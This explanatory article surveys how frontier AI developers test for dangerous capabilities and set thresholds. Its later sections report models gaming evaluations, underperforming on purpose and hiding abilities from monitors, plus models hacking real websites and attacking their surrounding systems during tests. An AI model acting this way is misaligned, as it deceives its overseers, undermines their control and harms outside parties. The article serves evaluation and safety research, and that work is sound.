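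OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and doesn't define capability levels for it, as it does for the other three categories. The company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

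Anthropic also decided in 2025 that persuasion was too poorly understood to include in its commitments, but Google DeepMind has a threshold for it. The three companies were looking at similar models, so they probably disagree more about how to define and measure the harm than about what the models can do.

### Cyber after April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results in April 2026 changed these lists very little. Google DeepMind's new framework, published ten days after Anthropic announced the model, kept the existing cyber threshold and added a lower tracked level for biological weapons but not for cyber. Anthropic revised its policy in late April, May and July without adding a cyber threshold. That policy covers extreme catastrophes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic may not expect cyberattacks to cause one.

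A developer can test for a capability without setting a threshold for it. In 2025, Anthropic committed to testing its models' cyber abilities even without a threshold, and it clearly took the results for Mythos Preview seriously. But because it had not stated a threshold in advance, people outside the company cannot check its decision against one.

OpenAI kept the same list of capabilities but rated Astra higher than its earlier models, which it had rated no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that level. OpenAI also promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's criteria and categories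 may change.

### Keeping tests hard enough

After choosing a capability, evaluators have to decide how hard its tests should be. They learn about as little from a test that every model fails as from one that every model passes.

| Old model's score | New model's expected score | Typical error from luck in the old score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 50% | 67% | 5 points |
| 97% | 98.5% | 2 points |

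Only the test in the middle row would clearly show the improvement. Evaluators therefore build tests ranging from easy to very hard, so that at least one suits the current model and harder ones are ready for the next.

Trends help evaluators estimate how long each test will stay useful. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% to 76% in three months, an increase in the odds of success by a factor of about 8.6. Another increase by that factor over the next three months would have taken the score to about 96%. A harder test that took three months to build, starting in November 2025, would have been ready just as the old one stopped being useful.

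Evaluators use the early tests in a series mainly to rule out danger. OpenAI notes that some tests can help show that a model is below a capability threshold, but a high score does not establish that the model has crossed it. It therefore starts with automated tests and saves expert assessments and laboratory studies for models that need a closer look.

Anthropic used a precursor capability in a similar way in 2025. It assumed that a model could not automate AI research if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This checkpoint saved a lot of work for a short time, but by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of more than five hours on METR's tasks, so the checkpoint could no longer rule out much.

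In biology, evaluators add harder tests as models become more capable. OpenAI gave Astra four tests on the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a known biological weapon, and four harder ones on skills related to designing new biological agents. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level.

| Test | Level tested | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
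|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63% |
| Correcting published protocols | High | 54% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | High | 36% | 63% |
| Predicting how altered viral shells perform | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how changes affect a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |

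The percentages count every refusal as correct, so they are upper estimates. In the remaining Critical test, models predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Scores measure error, so lower is better, and Astra's best score of 12.6 missed the threshold of 9.4 by a wide margin.

Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. OpenAI is now considering retiring the tests on hands-on knowledge and unpublished protocols because models may have saturated them. Models can saturate a test while scoring well below 100% if, for example, some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors. Astra could still score higher on the harder tests, and OpenAI built three of them from unpublished experimental data so that models could not have seen the answers during training.

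Evaluators may replace a test that isn't saturated if its design gives away information about the answers. OpenAI is retiring a test in which the model has to identify which protein in a group of five binds to a target. Astra scored zero, so the test could still have measured plenty of improvement. But researchers who read the transcripts found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that each group had exactly one right answer.

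A new test has no past scores to show a trend. OpenAI partly solved this by also giving its new tests to Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 0.53 on the viral shells test, the same as Astra, and 0.43 on the coronavirus entry test, close to Astra's 0.45. On the protein test, Sol scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40. Two models are too few for a forecast, but these results suggest that ability on these tasks is not rising nearly as fast as hacking ability.

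### A ladder for cyber

A simple series of cybersecurity tests, ordered by difficulty, might start with exercises that test one skill in isolation. Next, the model would have to write a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, then carry out an attack with many connected steps, and finally attack well-defended software whose flaws nobody has discovered. The harder tasks take much more work to build and mark, so evaluators concentrate on tasks near the level they expect the next model to reach.

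GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on most of the easiest of these tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports an average success rate of 100% on single challenges in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where Sol had scored 85%. Only the evasion challenges still left room for improvement, with Astra at 52% and Sol at 51%. The ability to evade detection therefore seems to be improving much more slowly than the ability to break in, which an average across all the challenges would hide.

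OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the next step, writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did far better than Sol and used much less text, so memorised answers cannot explain the whole improvement.

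The longer scenarios remained useful, and Astra completed one that no OpenAI model had solved before. For the hardest tests, OpenAI replaced the fixed benchmark with experts who directed the model at a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into attacks that escaped the browser's protections and gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

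Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", though it thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The two teams may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of help. At this level, the result depends heavily on what the experts count as hardened, and a single percentage is not enough to determine whether a model is dangerous.

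### Abilities nobody has imagined

Evaluators can only plot a trend for something they already measure, so choosing tests based on trends could lead them to study the dangers that are easiest to measure and miss the ones that matter most. The developers' own rules lend this concern some support. OpenAI requires a tracked capability to be measurable, and Anthropic started with AI research partly because it is easier to assess.

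Watch lists help with dangers that people can describe but not yet measure. OpenAI has committed to improving the threat models and tests for its Research Categories and to reviewing them periodically. It also names a possible response for each category, but it does not state how strong a capability would have to be before it responds, so a danger could stay on the list for too long.

Watch lists don't cover abilities that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns", and Anthropic said in 2024 that it had stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss emerging risks.

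Evaluators can find such abilities by letting experts explore a model without a fixed set of questions and closely examine what it does. In OpenAI's test with recent V8 flaws, Astra was supposed to exploit vulnerabilities that were already public. It also found and used two that nobody had reported. A program that only recorded whether each exploit worked could have counted these as ordinary successes. Exploration is slow, though, and a biologist will mostly notice biological abilities. There are also far too many possible requests to try them all, as AI Dungeon players showed with GPT-3.

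Evaluators can also monitor general ability, which does not require them to guess the specific danger. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, along with a model's size and training history, to help decide whether a new version needs a full assessment. It sometimes checks models behind the frontier in the same way. An unexpectedly large improvement is a reason to test more thoroughly, but it does not show which dangerous capabilities to test for. A narrow ability could also appear without changing the average benchmark score much, just as one skill barely affects a model's total loss.

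Reports from actual use can reveal what both methods miss. Google DeepMind monitors its models after release and uses what it learns to improve its tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 changes, argues that small-scale misuse of a model will probably occur and be noticed before any large-scale misuse. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could then withdraw it.

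This argument is reasonable for fraud or routine hacking, but much weaker for a biological attack, where the first successful misuse could be catastrophic. It also fails if the developer has published the model's weights or a thief has copied them, because nobody can then withdraw the model. Waiting for reports is least acceptable for risks whose harm is instant or irreparable, which OpenAI tracks.

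The record so far is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's 2023 list already included cybersecurity, the first area in which the company rated a model Critical. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its policy had no cyber threshold, which shows that a developer can respond to a danger its formal list does not fully cover. But both companies had been watching cyber for years, so these cases are weak evidence of how they would handle a complete surprise.

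In July 2026, an evaluation led to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The test measures what models tend to do more than what they can do, but it shows the drawback of learning from incidents, since OpenAI built it only after its models had broken into a real company.

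## How can a test miss a capability the model already has?

An evaluation designed to find a dangerous capability can still miss it if the testers get less out of the model than a determined attacker would. They may prompt it poorly, give it too little computing time, or make too few attempts to see a rare success. Outside testers often lack the access they need to do better. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

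### Weak elicitation

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much elicitation matters. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is software that breaks up a task and feeds the results back to the model. They compared the techniques by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test by itself and 60% with a browser. If a model trained with five times the compute would have scored 60% without a browser, then the browser is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute.

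Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training. An evaluator who leaves out such a technique may in effect be testing a model trained with a fifth of the compute.

These figures come from existing results, usually on tasks that suited the technique, so the gain on a particular dangerous task could be much smaller. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools without special prompting, so a clever prompt probably adds less now.

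Developers' tests have sometimes drawn out much less than a model could do. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2024, it said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. After a critic questioned this, an employee who had worked on the policy clarified that "there was significant under-elicitation" in the tests. He thought the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken them across.

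This argument is reasonable for a weak model, but it depends on knowing roughly what better elicitation would have added, which is hard to judge without trying it. It also becomes less convincing as models approach a threshold.

Fine-tuning is one of the best ways to reveal a capability that a test has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) on models whose abilities they had hidden. They trained each model to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Anyone who tested the model without the password would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

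The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover it fully. A few examples would hardly teach a model a difficult skill from scratch, so the fine-tuning must mostly have brought out an ability the model already had. Training on one task could also unlock others, even ones hidden behind different passwords. Evaluators might therefore be able to fine-tune a model on a harmless task and reveal a dangerous ability that they could not responsibly demonstrate.

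Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's answers, often worked too, but the researchers thought fine-tuning could be unreliable without good demonstrations. That could become a serious problem once models can do things no human expert can demonstrate. The locked models also had no tendency to resist being unlocked, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model that underperforms on purpose.

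### Scores depend on the testing budget

A model can often do better on a task if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Its score therefore depends on inference compute, the computation used to run it after training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) examines how quickly scores improve with this spending. In the middle of a test's range, they tend to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of inference compute:

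score ≈ a + b·log₁₀(C)

where C is the inference compute per task, a is the score when C is 1, and b is the number of points gained each time C grows tenfold. For an invented test with a = 20 and b = 20, and with compute measured by its cost in dollars, this gives:

| Spending per task | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 | 20% |
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 60% |
| $1,000 | 80% |

An evaluator who spends $10 per task would report that the model usually fails, even though it would usually succeed for an attacker willing to spend $1,000.

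Spending can differ this much in practice. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, versions of OpenAI's o1 scored up to 32% and the most expensive version of o3 scored 88%. That version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost, so the scores did not show how much of the improvement came from a better model.

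Forethought warned that such comparisons were leading people to overestimate AI progress. It expected computing costs to fall about fourfold each year, so o3's performance would take around five years to become a thousand times cheaper. The same numbers are a reason to spend more on safety testing, because someone trying to break into a bank might consider $3,000 cheap, and an expensive test shows early what ordinary users will be able to afford later.

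A test with a single fixed budget, like the token limit in AISI's hacking tests, makes models easier to compare but can miss much of what they can do. Evaluators can partly fix this by testing at several budgets and plotting the scores. They need the whole curve because some models gain more from extra computation than others, so two models with the same score at $10 could have very different scores at $1,000. Extending the curve beyond the largest budget tested is riskier because the score will level off somewhere, and the evaluator may not know where.

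### Successes too rare to see

Even with good elicitation and a large budget, a model may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds on each independent trial with probability p, it fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest success rate compatible with n straight failures at 95% confidence.

| Trials, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
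|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A model that fails all 300 attempts in a test could still succeed up to about 10,000 times in a million attempts, or it could never succeed, and the test can't show which.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attempts. Models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as METR found with GPT-5, so trying three tasks 100 times each provides much less reassurance than trying 300 different ones.

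Running hundreds of thousands of trials is often too expensive, especially if each takes hours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to extrapolate from smaller samples. They begin by estimating, for each query in a sample, the probability that the model's response shows a particular harmful behaviour. This probability can be far too low to measure by counting responses. But if the behaviour is a specific piece of text, an evaluator can calculate the probability that the model will write it without waiting for that to happen.

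Most queries have almost no chance of producing the behaviour, so the risk comes mainly from a few unusual ones. The researchers therefore look at the highest probabilities in the sample and fit a curve to show how the maximum rises as the number of queries grows. Their fit implies that

−log(p_max) ≈ A·n^(−k)

where p_max is the probability for the worst of n queries, and A and k are constants. It has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates, with the number of queries in place of compute. Here is an invented example in which the evaluator has tested 1,000 queries and wants to know what will happen with more.

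| Number of queries | −log(p_max) | Chance of harmful behaviour on the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The evaluator would almost certainly see no harmful responses in the test, but could still predict trouble once the model has a million users.

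Jones and colleagues tried the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and about 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast is still much better than concluding that the risk is zero because the behaviour didn't appear in a test.

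The forecasts apply only to queries like those in the sample. Attackers who learn from failed attempts may find worse queries than ordinary users would send. The evaluator also has to know which behaviour to look for.

OpenAI has since tried simulating a model's deployment before release. In June 2026, it reported results from about 1.3 million conversations. Its estimates of how often behaviours would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but it could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour could occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

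### What outside evaluators get to see

Many of these remedies require more access than outside evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Access level | What evaluators can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, with minimal information | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
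| Grey-box, with substantial information | Also see some internal data, such as token probabilities | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| White-box, with comprehensive information | Also examine the whole network and fine-tune it | Very large jumps in ability, or when the results will decide a release |

Under this scheme, an evaluator with black-box access can't fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden ability. If evaluators can use only the public version, the developer's safeguards may also block dangerous requests that the model could otherwise fulfil, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials to get a reliable result.

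Evaluators also have little time to fix a broken test or design a new one for an unexpected result. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

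METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, with its reasoning visible, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The benchmark scores were probably more informative than anything METR could have measured in ten days, but relying on Anthropic made the assessment less independent.

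Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026 and gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

With this access, METR took a more worrying view than Anthropic of how much the models had sped up AI progress. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, caused by automated research, as an early warning. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought its models had sped up progress by somewhat less than that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds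 it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, so readers cannot check that evidence themselves. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the question for METR.

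Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which files. If so, developers could largely fix outside evaluators' lack of access.

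### Models that recognise a test

More money, time and access would do much to fix the problems described so far. They help less if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because the evaluator then can't assume that the results show what the model would do elsewhere.

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes abilities and behaviours that undermine human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". It calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. It also notes that developers increasingly use AI systems to run safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check the testing itself.

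An Anthropic experiment that thezvi describes shows how much a model's beliefs about a test can affect the result. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. On one coding test, the model cheated much less when they presented the task as an evaluation of cheating. It often reasoned that the evaluation called for not cheating. Presenting the task this way made little difference to the model before this training.

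The experiment measured what the model tended to do, and the researchers had deliberately trained it to seek high scores, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models hold back on capability tests. But a model that can work out what its testers want to see could, in principle, do badly on purpose on a test of hacking or biology.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning GPT-5 produced during METR's tests. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI a list of questions to check that nothing about the model or its training would make the results misleading.

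This method works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. If developers reward or penalise the reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead. When METR later reviewed an Anthropic risk assessment, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make the reasoning harder to monitor. thezvi also lists grading pressure on the reasoning among the problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

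Running more tests does little to detect deliberate underperformance. If a model succeeds only rarely, running ten times as many independent trials without a success lowers the highest success rate consistent with the results by a factor of ten. But if a model recognises one test, it will probably recognise similar ones, and a thousand of them may give the same false result. Evaluators need different kinds of evidence, such as fine-tuning, examination of the network's internal workings and records of real use. This evidence can't prove that a model isn't hiding an ability, but it can make that possibility much less likely.

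Tests of whether a model would try to cause harm have a related problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the safety benchmarks. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control.

### Covert abilities and sudden changes

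Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic's term for the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate and restrain a model. The assessment covers models that existed on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

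As thezvi recounts, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. For example, the company argues that it would probably have noticed if its models were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims contrary to what their developers intended. The fact that it has not noticed serious misalignment is good evidence only if the models cannot hide such behaviour.

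The company's evidence is that its models did badly on tests of skills such as disguising what they do and reasoning without writing it down. thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably right for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them from these tests too.

According to thezvi, models in one set of evaluations had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 cases and hacked real websites in three. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. The models did not need covert capabilities to escape notice, because nobody was checking for this behavior.

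Anthropic says its assessment is limited partly because models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and because relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A larger model might therefore be able to evade oversight even if July's models could not.

thezvi expects sudden changes in behaviour for a different reason. A model might be able to evade oversight for some time without trying, because it judges that it would probably fail or that getting caught would be too costly. It could begin to try once a further improvement made success likely. An evaluator watching for attempts would then see nothing during the period when the ability developed. This is speculative, but it is a good reason to test directly whether a model can evade oversight, as Anthropic does, and not rely only on whether it has tried.

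Anthropic also has trouble measuring ordinary improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". On Anthropic's general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

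A harder test gave a different result. Anthropic asked models to find the underlying causes of technical problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos 5 got 50.3% right and Model 2 got 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff. An evaluator who relied on the general index could therefore have missed a sizeable improvement in the skill most relevant to automated research. Better tests can fix this kind of error, at least until models become too capable for those tests as well.

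Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) evaluated this rating for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of Anthropic's assessment and had not yet received the deeper access that Anthropic gave METR that month. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

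Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but they considered Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The reviewers agreed with the "low" rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. If the models have abilities that the tests missed, the main reason for the rating is wrong.

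## How are capability thresholds set?

A missed ability matters most when it would have taken the model past a capability threshold, so it matters where developers set these thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known virus. A risk threshold states how much harm, or how high a chance of harm, is acceptable. For example, a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

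Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about a capability only for the harm it could do. But risk thresholds are much harder to evaluate reliably. Aircraft regulators can ask that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has such data for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

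### From acceptable harm to a level of ability

A simple calculation connects the two. The expected number of extra deaths a year from one kind of attack is

N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of people who seriously try in a year, a is the number of attempts each person makes, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that an attempt succeeds with and without the model, and H is the average number of deaths per successful attack. The table uses invented numbers for a biological attack.

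| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Attempts per person | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected extra deaths a year | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the middle column, the model causes one extra attack every ten years. A reasonable person could defend any number in the table, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of a million.

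The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the answer is then about 25 to 40,000 deaths, which is still too wide to settle most decisions.

Suppose a regulator accepts at most 100 expected extra deaths a year. With the middle values, this limit allows the model to raise the success rate from 0.1% to at most 0.11%, an uplift of 1.1. With the low values, it allows an increase from 0.02% to 1.02%, an uplift of 51. Two people who agree about acceptable risk could therefore set very different capability thresholds because they estimate these values differently.

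If safeguards such as refusals and monitoring keep nine in ten would-be attackers from getting any help, the middle estimate falls from 1,000 deaths to 100. Capability thresholds deliberately leave out this effect because they are used to determine when a model needs safeguards.

Developers can test whether a novice with a model writes a workable protocol, but they can't test how many people want to start an epidemic. This is a good reason to base everyday decisions on ability. But a developer that sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk has still made an assumption about it, and nobody else can check that assumption.

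### The thresholds in force

The table paraphrases the main thresholds for biology and AI research. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy, OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 wording of its Critical Capability Levels.

| Developer and domain | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
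| OpenAI, biology | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Anthropic, AI research | Can replace all its research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | None |
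| OpenAI, AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | Can automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost |

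Google DeepMind's biology level comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm. The others describe abilities and leave the harm mostly implicit.

The wording of thresholds can hide large differences. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal pace, while OpenAI's Critical level is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, twice the pace means 81-fold annual growth and five times the pace means about 59,000-fold. Two developers with identical models could therefore truthfully report very different results.

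Each comparison also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the help its models give in biology with what people could get from the tools of 2021. When Anthropic judges help with new weapons, its baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed year stops the standard from drifting. If each new model gave 1.3 times as much help as the last, no single release would look alarming, but the fifth would give 3.7 times as much help as the original baseline.

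Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The February version, part of a new policy, covered models that could give expert-backed teams significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new version also covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A model that only speeds up such a team's work would no longer meet the threshold.

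### How words become a test score

An evaluator can't tell from a phrase such as "significantly help" what score should cause concern. In 2025, Anthropic explained in more detail that, for biological weapons, it would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Even so, Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would concern it.

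Nobody could run that comparison in full, so Anthropic used proxy tasks. In one, volunteers drafted plans to acquire a bioweapon, and experts graded the plans. Anthropic derived two limits for this test from a simple model of the risk and published them in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. An uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the added risk acceptable.

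Volunteers with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a 2.5-fold uplift. That was just under the lower limit of 2.8, but each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true uplift could easily have been above the limit.

No model could have reached the upper limit of 5. The group without AI scored 25%, so the ratio could not exceed 4. Evaluators can catch such mistakes by calculating the highest possible score in advance.

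### Acting as if the threshold is passed

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a rule for unclear results like this. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold, but it could not rule out that they had reached it.

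Anthropic first applied the rule to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had passed the biological weapons threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had passed. It therefore turned on stronger protections, including classifiers that block dangerous biological questions and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could still rule out the next threshold up. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, gave an uplift of 1.7 and kept the ordinary safeguards.

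The rule makes sense when unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. If missing safeguards would do 100 times as much harm, a developer should add them once it sees more than a 1% chance that the model has passed the threshold. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a vague result costs them money and annoys their customers. OpenAI took the same precaution when it treated GPT-6 Astra as High for biology.

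A capability threshold is harder to follow when the safeguards are expensive or do not exist yet, and when every test is close to saturated. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It decided that the model could not, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the autonomy tests were saturated.

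Sixteen people who use a model every day may judge its abilities better than an outdated benchmark does. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders can't repeat the test. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, which was similar to the safety argument the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

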